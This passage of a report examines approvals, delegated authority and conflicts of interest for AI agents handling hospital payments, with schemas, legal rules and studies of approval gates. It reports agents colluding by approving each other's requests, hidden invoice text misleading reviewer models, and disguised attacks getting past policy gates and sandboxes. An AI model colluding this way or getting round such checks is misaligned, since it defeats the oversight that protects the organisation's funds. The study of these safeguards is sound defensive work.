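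The design also separates having authority from being able to use it now. If Jane's identity document expires, she remains finance director but may have to prove her identity again before approving anything. A payment can go ahead only if ten conditions are all true. Valid authority and the required approvals are separate conditions, and Blackburn and colleagues state that approval "cannot cure a lack of authority". An approval from an unauthorised director would therefore fail, however strongly the software had verified the director's identity.

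This arrangement is sensible, but the example gives the authority to Jane by name. If Acme wanted her successor to have the same power immediately, the entry would have to name her office instead. According to the paper, the system cannot prevent authorised people from colluding or being deceived about an invoice, and it cannot correct wrong data from an official source.

### A language model as approver

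The logic of institutional power allows a hospital to designate a model as an approver. The hospital could adopt a rule that a certain output from a certain model counts as approval of an invoice below £1,000. Some laws would forbid this for particular decisions. Article 14(5) requires the two confirmations to come from natural persons, and the US criteria for choosing contracting officers include character and reputation, which presuppose a human candidate.

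The lack of accountability is a stronger objection to using a model as an approver than the logical one. Under the federal rules, contracting officers' representatives may be personally liable for unauthorised acts, and the health department's staff can face discipline for them. A hospital cannot discipline a model, so it would have to name a person to answer for the model's approvals, and that person would need enough time and information to supervise them.

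Ordinary software can check simple conditions for approval, such as a known supplier and an amount below £1,000, without a model. A model becomes useful when approval requires judgment, but its mistakes are also hardest to detect in those cases.

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested how much power a model should have when it reviews another model's decision. One model had to choose, from seven options, the one with the greatest overall benefit among those that satisfied a fixed constraint. A reviewing model saw the same information and the proposed choice, and recommended an option.

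Ali applied two rules to each review. The first, broad override, replaced the original choice with any readable recommendation. The second, an evidence gate, did so only if the reviewer's record showed that the original broke the constraint and the new option satisfied it. Software checked the record against the task data. Both rules used the same review, so any difference in the result came from the reviewer's authority rather than from a change in its reasoning.

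The reviewers were two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each reviewed 96 tasks about choosing a policy for people with different preferences, and 96 about choosing a portfolio of public projects that stayed within a budget and gave a protected group a minimum level of coverage. Every task appeared with three starting proposals: the best option, one that broke the constraint, and one that satisfied it but was not best. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of best choices with the evidence gate, compared with broad override.

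| Task and reviewer | Best option proposed | Constraint broken | Allowed but not best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Policy, Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio, Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

In the policy tasks, each reviewer with broad override replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. The gate prevented all of these errors because it lets reviewers replace only proposals that break a constraint, and a correct proposal breaks none. It also blocked every improvement to proposals that were allowed but not the best, and in the portfolio tasks this loss was large.

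Which rule works better overall depends on the proposals. If π is the share of each type of proposal and δ is the gate's effect on that type, the total effect is:

Δ = π_C δ_C + π_V δ_V + π_U δ_U

If 70 per cent of proposals in Qwen's portfolio tasks are correct, 10 per cent break the constraint and 20 per cent are allowed but not best, the gate raises the rate of best choices by about 31 percentage points. If instead 20 per cent are correct and 70 per cent are allowed but not best, the gate lowers that rate by about 24 points. An organisation therefore needs to know how good its agent's proposals are before it decides how much power to give a reviewer.

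Ali then gave the reviewers an explicit choice on 48 of the policy tasks: keep the proposal, replace it, or escalate if they could not verify the comparison. Neither model escalated once in 144 reviews. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the constraint and all 48 that it could have improved. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones, three of which broke the constraint. But it replaced 47 of the 48 violating proposals with options that satisfied the constraint, and it found the best option in 30 of the 48 cases where the original was allowed but not best.

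The same menu made one reviewer too passive and the other too active. Both models are much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and they chose from tidy tables with known right answers, so the error rates may not apply in a hospital's finance office. But the experiment is a good reason not to let a model decide when a person should take over. The hospital's software can send every payment above £25,000 to the designated approver, whatever the model recommends.

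A model could still have a narrow power to stop a payment, for instance by citing an invoice amount and an approver's limit that software can compare. Ali suggests a similar division, in which changes that require judgment go to a person or another vote, but did not test it. The gate would protect only the duties written into it. If it covered only amounts and limits, the model would have no grounds to block Tom's approval of a payment to a company in which he owns shares.

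## Conflicts of interest

Tom owns shares in Northway, so he may gain if the hospital keeps paying the company's invoices. A person has a conflict of interest when they make a decision on someone else's behalf and have an interest of their own that could bias it. The risk of bias is enough, so Tom has a conflict even if his approval on 3 June was sound.

Four kinds of conflict matter for approvals, and each requires different facts in the authority record:

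| Conflict | Example | Facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approving one's own request | Tom orders the goods and approves the invoice | Who made the request |
| A financial stake | Tom owns shares in Northway | Who owns what |
| A personal relationship | Tom's sister runs Northway's sales team | Who is close to whom |
| Serving two principals | Northway also pays Tom as an adviser | Who else each person works for |

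Separation of duties bars people from approving their own requests. The rule applies to everyone, and a verifier can check it using only the names attached to each step. The other conflicts depend on the counterparty. Tom's shares matter for a payment to Northway but not for one to the electricity company.

### The query that removes Tom

The original Northway record includes Tom's shares, but no rule in its schema uses them. A revised schema can link each approver's interests to the company that would receive the money:

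```
type supplier
  relations
    define shareholder: [user]
    define relative: [user]
    define adviser: [user]
    define interested: shareholder or relative or adviser
type invoice
  relations
    define budget: [budget]
    define payee: [supplier]
    define requested_by: [user]
    define approved_by: [user]
    define conflicted: requested_by or interested from payee
    define power_to_approve: power_to_approve from budget
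    define eligible_approver: power_to_approve but not conflicted
```

The last line uses set exclusion to remove anyone who made the request or has an interest in the payee. On 3 June, the verifier runs this check:

Check(user:tom, eligible_approver, invoice:northway-v1)

1. Tom has the power to approve the invoice, as the earlier check established.
2. Tom did not request the payment, so he is not excluded on that ground.
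3. The payee is Northway. Tom is a shareholder of Northway, so he is in the "interested" set and therefore in the "conflicted" set.
4. The exclusion removes him, and the answer is no.

The schema keeps `power_to_approve` and `eligible_approver` separate so that an auditor can see why a check failed. Tom held the right role, and the check failed only because of his shares. The separation also lets the hospital decide later what effect a conflict has, a legal question with more than one answer.

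### Conflicts that depend on history

Some conflicts arise from what a person has already seen. In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash published the Chinese Wall model, named after the barriers that financial firms put between teams advising rival clients. The model groups competing companies into classes. A person may choose any company in a class, but after reading its confidential data may not read that of any other company in the class.

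Suppose a software firm runs sales agents for several suppliers. Northway and its rival Eastvale both sell surgical gloves and form one class, while a bank belongs to another. An agent that has read Northway's prices may read more about Northway, or about the bank, but nothing confidential about Eastvale. Write c(o) for the company that a file o concerns, k(o) for that company's class, and H for the set of files the agent has already read. The agent may read o if, for every file h in H:

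c(o) = c(h) or k(o) ≠ k(h)

Information can still leak under this rule. One agent could read Northway's prices and copy them into the bank's file, where a second agent working for Eastvale could read them. Brewer and Nash therefore restricted writing too. An agent may write to a company's file only if it cannot read any other company's data, except data disguised so that nobody can tell which company it concerns.

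Relation tuples can express the reading rule if the software adds a tuple whenever an agent reads a company's data. The software must grant and record access in a single step, or an agent could request two rival companies' files at once and receive both.

Two sessions of one AI agent may share a memory store, so a new session with no recorded reads could already have access to Northway's prices. The firm should attach the history of reads to the memory store and apply it to every session that uses the store.

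### Silence in the record

Lena approved version 2 of the invoice on 5 June. The record contains no link between her and Northway, so the schema above treats her as free of conflicts. But the missing tuple could mean either that she has no interest in Northway or that the hospital never sent her the form.

A verifier therefore needs three values:

| Entry for a person and a supplier | Value | What the verifier should do |
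|---|---|---|
| An interest | Declared | Apply the hospital's rule on conflicts |
| A dated statement of no interest | Declared none | Continue |
| Nothing | Never asked | Hold the payment and ask |

The schema can store an approver's statement that they have no interest as its own relation, `declared_none`, and require it for eligibility instead of only checking that no interest is recorded. Lena, who has not answered, would then fail the check until she made that statement. Tom, who has an interest, would fail too, so the software has to run a second query on the "interested" set to distinguish a missing answer from a conflict.

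The verifier needs to request a declaration of interests only from a person who has the power to approve the payment and whose interests in the supplier are unknown. Someone without that power is ineligible whatever their interests, so there is no need for the tedious process of asking everyone about every supplier.

What an omission shows also depends on what the form asked. If Lena had listed all her shareholdings on an annual form, the absence of Northway from the list would be good evidence that she had no shares in it on that date. If the form asked only about directorships, the omission would not show whether she had shares. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose that each important record in an audit of an AI agent should state whether the observation finished, what it covered and what it left out. A declaration of interests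 could include the same details, along with its date.

### How many links count

Tom's own shares are an easy case, but a conflict can also be indirect. For example, Tom's wife might work for an investment firm that owns part of Northway's parent company. Software can follow these links, but someone has to decide how many steps it should follow. If every person and company had ten links, three steps would reach as many as 1,000 others, and a hospital that treated every link as a conflict might have no eligible approvers.

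US federal law uses a fixed list of relationships. The US Code's *§208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) covers the financial interests of an official's spouse, minor child and general partner. It also covers the interests of any organisation in which the official serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee, and of anyone with whom the official is negotiating or has arranged future employment. A verifier could check such a list with one lookup for each relationship. However, the list's limits are arbitrary, since it includes an official's minor son but not an adult son. The section also applies only to interests that the official knows about, and a record of share ownership cannot show whether the official knows.

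Delaware, whose law governs many large US companies, uses a standard instead. Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, a director's familial, financial, professional or other relationship with an interested person is material if it "would reasonably be expected to impair the objectivity of the director's judgment". Software cannot compute whether a relationship is material from a list of links, but it can record that somebody with the authority to judge the question has done so. Section 144 gives weight to such a decision. If the board of a listed company has found that a director meets the stock exchange's tests of independence, the law presumes that the director is disinterested in a transaction to which they are not a party, and a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise.

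Academic conferences apply fixed rules on a much larger scale. A conference with 20,000 papers and 20,000 reviewers has 400 million possible pairings, far too many for people to check. OpenReview, a website that manages peer review for large machine-learning conferences, computes the conflicts from its users' profiles. A profile lists the person's email addresses, past and present employers, and personal and professional relationships. The software looks for three kinds of match between a reviewer and each author of a paper:

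- They share an institution, which the software identifies by its internet domain. It ignores general email providers, since two people with Gmail addresses may have nothing else in common.
- One of them has listed the other, for example as a relative or a doctoral adviser.
- They have written a paper together.

A conference can choose how many years of history to count when checking for conflicts. The software stores each conflict as a link between the reviewer and the paper, and the program that assigns reviewers does not assign a paper to any reviewer linked to it.

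This works because a conference that wrongly excludes a reviewer still has thousands of others. It can stop two employees of a huge company from reviewing each other's work even if they have never met. A hospital with three possible approvers can't exclude people so freely. The opposite error occurs when a reviewer's profile omits a former employer, because the reviewer then appears to have no conflict with people there.

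The method also depends on people disclosing relationships they may want to hide. In 2021, the computer scientist Michael Littman described collusion rings at conferences, in which authors secretly told one another which papers were theirs, asked to review each other's papers and gave them good reviews. A ban on self-review would not have stopped these rings, because no author reviewed their own paper.

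### What a conflict does to an approval

A conflict of interest can have one of three consequences. The approval may be void, as if it had never been given. It may stand until somebody challenges it and has it set aside. Or it may remain valid, and the approver may only face punishment.

Section 208 mainly punishes the official. A federal employee commits an offence by taking part "personally and substantially" in a matter in which they know they or someone on the list has a financial interest. Taking part includes approving, recommending and giving advice, so an official with a conflict cannot avoid the law by leaving the final signature to a colleague. PolicyRisk's *§208 Acts Affecting a Personal Financial Interest*, a summary updated in April 2026, describes the same ban.

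An employee with such an interest must normally stay out of the matter. The Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) describes two exceptions, an individual waiver and an exemption by regulation. For the usual waiver, the employee must fully disclose the interest to the official responsible for their appointment. Before the employee acts, that official must decide in writing that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the employee's work. For a member of an advisory committee, the official may instead certify that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. Regulations can exempt whole classes of interest as too remote or too small to matter.

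If the hospital had the same rule, Tom's disclosure in March would not have been enough. He would also have needed a written waiver before 3 June, and the Northway record contains none. A waiver on 4 June would have been too late, because he had already given his approval. The authority record should therefore store disclosures and waivers separately, with each waiver's issuer, date and scope. The schema can then define a barred approver as someone who is "interested but not waived".

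Breaking section 208 does not automatically undo the official's decision. Under *18 USC 218*, the President or the head of the agency may declare a contract or decision void and rescind it, but only after a final conviction for an offence related to it. Courts can refuse to enforce a contract without a conviction. In *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court did so under an earlier version of the conflict law, although the government consultant with the conflict had not been convicted of any offence. He had helped negotiate a contract for a power plant while he was an officer of a bank that stood to gain from financing the plant.

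Delaware's section 144 covers deals in which a company's directors or officers have an interest. Before 2025, it provided that such a contract was not "void or voidable" solely because of the interest if the company met certain conditions. The Delaware State Senate's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) replaced that wording with protection for the directors and officers themselves from damages and court orders based on the interest. The law firm Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity and Overhauls Rules Governing Conflicted Transactions* (2025) notes that the old section did not address the standards of conduct for interested directors, which courts had developed case by case. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendment on 27 February 2026, as Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) reports.

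For deals that do not involve a controlling stockholder, a company can obtain the protection in any of three ways:

1. Disinterested directors who know the material facts approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence.
2. Disinterested stockholders approve or ratify it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
3. The deal is fair to the company and its stockholders.

Software can check much of the directors' vote. Let D be the set of disinterested directors then serving and A the set of directors who voted in favour. The vote passes if:

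|A ∩ D| > |D| / 2

On a board of seven with four disinterested directors, three of those four must vote in favour. Interested directors count towards the quorum, but their votes do not count towards this majority. If only three of the seven were disinterested, a committee of at least two disinterested directors would have to approve or recommend the deal. An authority record can't settle whether the deal is fair, because fairness is a judgment about the deal itself.

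| | Section 208 | Section 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can clear the interest | The appointing official, or a general regulation | Disinterested directors or stockholders |
| Clearance afterwards | Not by the usual waiver | Stockholders may ratify |
| Risk to the person | Criminal or civil penalties | Damages or a court order |
| Risk to the decision | Rescission after a conviction, among other remedies | Challenge in court |

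Section 144 also treats conflicts of interest separately from authority. Even if disinterested directors have approved a deal, someone can still challenge it in court on the ground that the company did not follow its own authorisation procedures. Similarly, a waiver for Tom's shares would not raise his £50,000 limit.

Neither statute makes a conflicted approval void from the start, but a hospital may adopt a stricter rule. It has good reason to do so for payments, because recovering money is harder than delaying a payment. A payment gateway could hold any payment whose only approval came from someone with an unwaived interest, and ask another eligible approver to review it. The record should still show that Tom approved version 1 and why the gateway did not rely on his approval.

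### Agents that approve each other's requests

Separation of duties usually requires the approver and the requester to be different. Two AI agents can follow this rule and still authorise anything by approving each other's requests. In the hospital, for example, a purchasing agent and a review agent could approve each other's payments. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) quotes an analysis by the company Kovrr on how agents differ from humans, who cannot approve their own requests: "Agents can, by routing through each other."

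AULA's ban on approving a sub-agent's requests covers a parent and its sub-agent, but two sub-agents of one parent could still approve each other's. A better test compares the people behind the agents. If the record names a responsible person for each agent, the verifier can require:

responsible(approver) ≠ responsible(requester)

The approval fails if the purchasing clerk is responsible for both agents, but passes if Lena is responsible for the review agent. The test has to compare the people responsible, because all the hospital's agents ultimately act for the hospital and would fail a test that compared organisations.

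Someone could still change the rules so that the test no longer applied. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) describes a design for organisations that use many agents, in which agents have no write access to the policies that govern them. One person drafts a policy and two others sign it. The paper argues that separating powers is useful only if their holders cannot collude, and that an attacker would have to compromise two human identities to change a policy.

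Different responsible people do not guarantee different judgments. If both agents run on the same language model, text hidden in an invoice that misleads one may well mislead the other. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales:

- who controls and pays the auditor;
- whether it shares a model, tools or other components with the system under audit;
- whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

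The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an outside auditor that runs the hospital's own model gets a 0. If a supplier won't disclose its model and other components, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1, under the rule "unknown is not independent". A missing declaration of interests should be treated the same way.

They also calculate how much a second reviewer helps. Let p be each reviewer's chance of missing a fault, and ρ the correlation between their misses. Then:

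P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.10, two independent reviewers both miss 1 per cent of faults. If their misses are perfectly correlated, they both miss 10 per cent, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because n reviewers are worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which the votes of nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.44, so using models from different companies helped less than one might expect.

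They apply the theory to an agent that checks invoices and misses a duplicate with altered payee details. An internal team using a second agent from the same model family has a 5.9 per cent chance of finding and reporting the duplicate. An outside firm using another company's model, fixed matching rules and tamper-evident records has a 90 per cent chance. These percentages follow from assumptions, including that 90 per cent of the same-family agent's misses have a common cause. They illustrate the argument and are not measurements of real agents.

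The experimental evidence is less favourable to having a different model do the checking. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small software services and its own tests for them. They planted 46 faults in reference versions of the services. The builder's tests detected 85.1 per cent of the faults on average. Tests written by the same model in a fresh context, without the builder's conversation, detected 95.4 per cent. Tests written by GPT-5.5, a model from another provider, also detected 85.1 per cent.

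A fresh context therefore helped, but a different provider did not. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, though, so the difference may reflect how good each was at the task. A different model should help most when the builder and a reviewer based on the same model would misread the instructions in the same way. This never happened, as the builder's programs were correct in every run. Nor did anyone try to deceive the reviewers, as someone submitting a fraudulent invoice would.

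For the Northway payment, a second agent in a fresh context could be a useful extra check, but the hospital should not count it as a second approver. The most independent check on the new bank account is for ordinary software, not a model, to compare the account number with the one in the supplier register and stop the payment if they differ.

### Two systems that separate duties

Jing built a system that divides an agent's work among four roles. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor later reviews the log. The gate is ordinary software with 17 rules, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. Jing tested the system on 313 cases, assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent. The cases included normal work, openly dangerous commands and disguised ones, such as a forbidden file path written in an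 unusual form.

| Configuration | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple text-matching gate | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| Four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Separating the roles helped a great deal, but 30.8 per cent of the disguised attacks still got through. The operating system's sandbox, which restricts the files a program can change, reduced this to 7.7 per cent. The sandbox also caused the refusals. It blocked work in some folders that the gate allowed, so 6 of 54 normal tasks failed. A hospital could have the same problem if its approval system and its payment gateway used different limits.

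The gate sometimes returns "ask", meaning a person must approve the action. For the main results, Jing counted every such action as having gone ahead, assuming that an agent with no human supervisor would approve its own request. The figures therefore describe a system in which asking for approval offers no protection. With a careful human approver, fewer attacks might succeed.

Instructions alone were a poor substitute for the gate. Jing told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action and tested them on a smaller sample of the cases. If every request for approval is counted as granted, the models let through between 89.8 and 100 per cent of the disguised attacks. One model treated the words "please execute this" as authorisation.

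The 7.7 per cent figure comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, five (7.6 per cent) took effect. But they were not the five that the simulation had predicted, and one deleted a file on a different disk volume, which the sandbox should have prevented. The study did not test agents that collude, so it does not show whether the design would stop two agents from approving each other's requests.

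Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, apply separation of duties to the documents that agents rely on. Their system stores approved versions of an organisation's policies and other reference material, and agents may read only published versions. If α(v) is the author of version v, the person p who publishes it must satisfy:

p ≠ α(v)

The rule applies even to reviewers, who can approve other people's documents. ContextNest enforces it in the programming interface that changes a document's status, so a modified app cannot bypass it by showing an author the "approve" button. In the hospital, the rule would stop whoever changed the £25,000 threshold from publishing the new version alone.

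However, the rule applies only in "governed" mode. The default is "ungoverned" mode, where the system approves new documents automatically. An organisation that switches to governed mode keeps its earlier approvals, so it should review any documents that only the author has checked. ContextNest also usually identifies people by email address, so someone with two addresses could write a document under one and approve it under the other. It leaves protection against impersonation to other systems.

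### When nobody is left to approve

Each exclusion leaves fewer people who can finish a task. Suppose the hospital requires a different person for each of the Northway payment's three steps. Priya is unavailable, and the hospital's rules let Lena approve payments below her usual range. Tom's colleague Sam can check bank details and release payments but not approve them.

| Step | People with the power | After excluding Tom |
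|---|---|---|
| Check the new bank account | Lena, Sam | Lena, Sam |
| Approve the invoice | Tom, Lena | Lena |
| Release the money | Lena, Sam | Lena, Sam |

Before the exclusion, Tom could approve the invoice while Lena and Sam each took one of the other steps. Without Tom, Lena has to approve it and Sam has to check the account. Nobody can then release the money, because Lena and Sam are each ineligible after doing an earlier step. Every step still has at least one candidate, so a verifier that evaluated each step separately would not detect the problem until the last one.

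A poor choice of who performs one step can also block a task that could have been completed. If the hospital dropped the separate release step, Sam could check the account and Lena could approve the invoice. But if Lena checked the account first, nobody could approve the invoice. In 1999, Elisa Bertino, Elena Ferrari and Vijay Atluri addressed this problem with a language for constraints on who performs each step, and algorithms that plan the assignments in advance so that an early choice does not make a later step impossible.

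The workflow satisfiability problem is to decide whether every step can be assigned to an authorised person without breaking any constraint. Qihua Wang and Ninghui Li (2010) showed that it is NP-complete, which means that a computer can quickly check a proposed assignment, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. A comparison with map colouring shows why. If each step is a country and each person a colour, a rule that two steps need different people becomes a rule that two countries need different colours.

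The difficulty of assigning people to steps without breaking the rules depends on the type of constraint. If the rules require only that certain steps have the same person or different people, the hard part of the calculation grows with the number of steps, not the number of staff. Wang and Li found strong evidence that this is not true for constraints based on arbitrary relationships between people, such as "the approver must not be related to the requester". This hardly matters for most payments, because five steps with ten candidates each give 100,000 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly.

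They also asked whether a task could still be finished if some people were absent. The Northway payment fails this test even without the conflict, because its three steps need three people and the hospital has only three available, so a single absence would block it. If the hospital repeated the check whenever someone went on leave or declared an interest, it would learn of a shortage before an urgent invoice arrived.

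If no valid assignment exists, the hospital has to either appoint another approver for this payment or change the rules. The law sometimes relaxes its own rule on conflicts of interest. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the US Supreme Court decided a case about federal judges' pay, although every federal judge had a stake in the result, because otherwise no judge could have heard it. A hospital might adopt a similar exception, naming an official who can invoke it and requiring a record of the reason. The software should not relax the rule by itself whenever it finds no valid assignment, because an agent could then evade separation of duties by first assigning the eligible approvers to other steps.

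## When an approval is valid

An approval records that someone said yes to something at a certain time. It is valid for an action only if that yes authorises the exact action the agent is about to take. Write q for the approval and a for the action. Seven conditions must all hold:

Valid(q, a) = Competent ∧ LiveChain ∧ Disinterested ∧ Match ∧ Unexpired ∧ Unused ∧ NotWithdrawn

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single false condition makes the approval invalid.

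- **Competent:** the rules give this approver the power to approve an action of this kind and size.
- **LiveChain:** every appointment or grant that links the approver to the organisation is in force.
- **Disinterested:** the approver has no interest that the rules treat as disqualifying.
- **Match:** the approval covers this exact action, down to the bank account.
- **Unexpired:** the approval's time limit has not passed.
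- **Unused:** no earlier action has already relied on the approval.
- **NotWithdrawn:** nobody entitled to cancel the approval has done so.

A condition can also be unknown, for example when an approver has made no declaration of interests. The verifier should then hold the payment until it has the missing fact, unless another condition is false.

### Tom's approval and Lena's

Suppose the payment sub-agent submits version 2 of the Northway invoice on 9 June. The basic facts aren't enough to decide whether the payment has a valid approval, so assume the hospital's record also includes these details. The finance director may approve any payment up to £100,000, including those that would normally go to the budget holder. An approver with an interest in the payee is disqualified unless that interest has been waived. Lena declared on 5 June that she had no interest in Northway. Approvals expire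 after 14 days.

| Condition | Tom's approval, 3 June | Lena's approval, 5 June |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | Yes, as deputy, up to £50,000 | Yes, as finance director, up to £100,000 |
| LiveChain | Yes, from the hospital to Priya to Tom | Yes, from the hospital to Lena |
| Disinterested | **No**, Tom has shares and no waiver | Yes, Lena declared no interest |
| Match | **No**, it covers version 1 and the old account | Yes, it covers version 2 and the new account |
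| Unexpired | Yes, until 17 June | Yes, until 19 June |
| Unused | Yes | Yes |
| NotWithdrawn | Yes | Yes |
| **Valid for version 2** | **No** | **Yes** |

Tom's approval fails for two separate reasons, so fixing only one would not make it valid. If the hospital had waived his interest before 3 June, his approval would have been valid for version 1 but still not for version 2. If Northway withdrew version 2 and asked for payment of version 1, the approval would match the invoice, but Tom's shares would still disqualify him. The payment gateway should report both failures, because a clerk who saw only the mismatch might ask Tom to approve version 2.

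Lena's approval meets all seven conditions, so the gateway may rely on it, provided the sub-agent's own chain of acting is also valid. But her approval doesn't prove that the new account belongs to Northway, which the hospital has to check separately.

### Binding an approval to one action

The usual way to test for a match is to compare digests, which identify a payment more exactly than a phrase like "the Northway invoice". A digest is a short, fixed-length code that a hash function such as SHA-256 computes from data. Changing one digit of an account number produces a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two payments with the same one. The gateway stores the digest of the payment Lena approves and later compares it with the digest of the actual tool call.

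The same payment can be written in more than one way. For example, reversing the two fields in `{"amount": 48000, "payee": "Northway"}` changes the digest but not the payment. Programs therefore convert the data to a standard form before computing the digest. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard for this, sorts the fields and specifies how to write numbers.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway that works this way. It also keeps its own copy of the approved call and runs that copy, refusing the agent if it later submits different details. In their scripted trials, approvals that did not name the action gave no protection against later changes, while the gateway stopped every such change. Of the eight approval mechanisms in existing agent software that they could measure for this protection, three provided it, one provided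 it partly and four let something other than the approved action run.

A version number covers a case that a digest can miss. Suppose Northway changes the bank account in version 3, then restores everything from version 2 in version 4. If the digest covers only the payment details, versions 2 and 4 have the same digest, so Lena's earlier approval would match version 4. But the hospital may well want her to look again at a supplier that has changed its account three times in a week. *From Evidence to Effect* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) treats identical contents submitted at different times as different versions and requires a new approval for each.

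An approval must be single-use, because neither a digest nor a version number stops the same payment from going out twice. The gateway marks the approval as used when it releases the money. As with shared budgets, it must check that the approval is unused and mark it as used in a single step.

The bank complicates this, because the hospital can't update its own database and the bank's in one step. In the design by Li and colleagues, the gateway first uses up the approval and reserves a unique key for the payment, and the receiving system accepts at most one payment per key. If the bank's reply gets lost, the gateway looks up the key. There are three possible results:

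1. The bank has paid, so it returns the original receipt.
2. The bank confirms that it has not paid, so the gateway checks the authority again and retries with the same key.
3. The bank cannot tell, so the payment stays pending.

This works only if the receiver cooperates by checking keys and answering such queries.

A generation number shows whether a permission has been continuous. Suppose the purchasing agent writes a payment file at 9:30. At 10:00 the hospital discovers a fault in the agent and withdraws its permission, and at 11:00, after a repair, it grants the permission again. Checking at noon only whether the agent has permission would not reveal the gap. If each new grant raises the generation number, the file carries generation 1 while the current permission is generation 2. The gateway can then reject the file, which the fault may have affected.

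### The "Admit" condition and its tests

Li and colleagues combine these mechanisms in a system called WTB, designed for agents that build on one another's work. They begin with two agents that contribute to a configuration file. The file passes every functional test, but one of the writers has since lost permission to edit it. Testing the file cannot reveal this, so the system must check the authority behind it separately. It lets an effect go ahead only if:

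Admit(b, S) = Fresh(C, S) ∧ MaterialChainMatches(m, v, C, S) ∧ ApprovalMatches(q, C, m, v) ∧ Unconsumed(q, S)

S is the state of the system just before the effect happens. The bundle b holds the contributors' records C, the material m, its version v and the approval q. "Fresh" holds only if each contribution comes from the current attempt at its task, that attempt has finished, and the contributor's permission has continued without a break. "MaterialChainMatches" requires the recorded contributions to lead to this exact version. "ApprovalMatches" requires the approval to be for these contributors, this material and this version, and "Unconsumed" ensures that the approval can be used only once.

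For Northway, the contributors would be the agent that read the invoice and the agent that wrote the payment instruction. The material would be the instruction, the version would be 2, and q would be Lena's approval. The condition covers the instruction's origin in more detail than the seven conditions above, but it has no term for the approver's competence or interests, so the hospital would have to check those separately.

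Li and colleagues removed parts one at a time to find out what each contributes. They wrote 20 situations, such as a repeated request or a permission withdrawn and granted again, and ran them on three systems for running agents, each with two databases. This made 120 cases for each of the eight implementations, or 960 in total. In half of the cases, the effect should go ahead.

| Implementation | Correct cases out of 120 | Unsafe effects | Legitimate cases handled correctly, out of 60 |
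|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three complete versions | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| Without exact-attempt binding | 108 | 12 | 60 |
| Without approval consumption | 108 | 12 | 48 |
| Without generation numbers | 114 | 6 | 60 |
| Without protection against late or conflicting reports | 102 | 6 | 48 |
| Without recovery after a lost reply | 114 | 0 | 54 |

Exact-attempt binding ties the evidence to the current attempt at a task. Without it, a result from an attempt the system had already replaced could still lead to an effect. Removing approval consumption, the single-use rule, let repeated requests take effect again. A system without recovery caused no unsafe effects but failed to complete six legitimate ones. In the hospital, that would mean payments stuck in the queue after the bank had already made them.

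Each omission caused its own kind of failure, so a hospital cannot replace one check with another. The counts of unsafe effects don't show which danger is greatest. Each situation ran on six combinations of agent system and database, so one failing situation would produce six unsafe effects and two would produce 12. The counts also don't measure how often repeated requests or outdated attempts occur in real organisations. One of the three complete versions was an independently written set of database checks, and it did as well as WTB, so which checks a product performs should matter more to a buyer than whose product it is.

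In 24 live executions, Li and colleagues also changed someone's authority after the system had accepted a task and the agent had started it, but before the result came back. In 12 runs, the change affected the permission that the action depended on, and the system blocked all 12 actions. In the other 12, the change was unrelated, and every action went ahead exactly once. A system that checked authority only at the start would have missed the relevant changes, while one that stopped after any change would have blocked the 12 actions whose permission was unaffected. The runs used two agent systems and involved no crashes or simultaneous changes, which would be harder to handle.

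### Whether the approver must still hold office

The "Admit" condition rechecks, just before the effect, that every contributor still has permission. It does not check whether the approver still holds office. If Lena retired on 7 June, two days after approving version 2 and two days before the payment, the condition would not detect it.

One answer is that Lena's approval lapsed when she left. Bucci, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, states as an axiom that a delegation must be evaluated at execution, because the conditions that made it valid when it was granted may no longer hold when an agent uses it. A person who loses authority halfway through a task will usually stop, but an agent continues until something stops it. After leaving, Lena also no longer reads messages about Northway and has no login with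 which to withdraw her approval.

But official acts ordinarily remain valid after the person who performed them leaves the post. A marriage remains valid after the registrar retires, and a contract that a finance director signed still binds the hospital when the director leaves. The federal ban on retroactively terminating contracting officers' appointments similarly protects past decisions. Lena approved the invoice on behalf of the hospital, which still exists. If approvals ended with the approver's appointment, everything that Lena had approved but the hospital had not yet paid would need a new decision on 7 June. Staff would also have to check whether the approver had changed jobs before relying on any approval.

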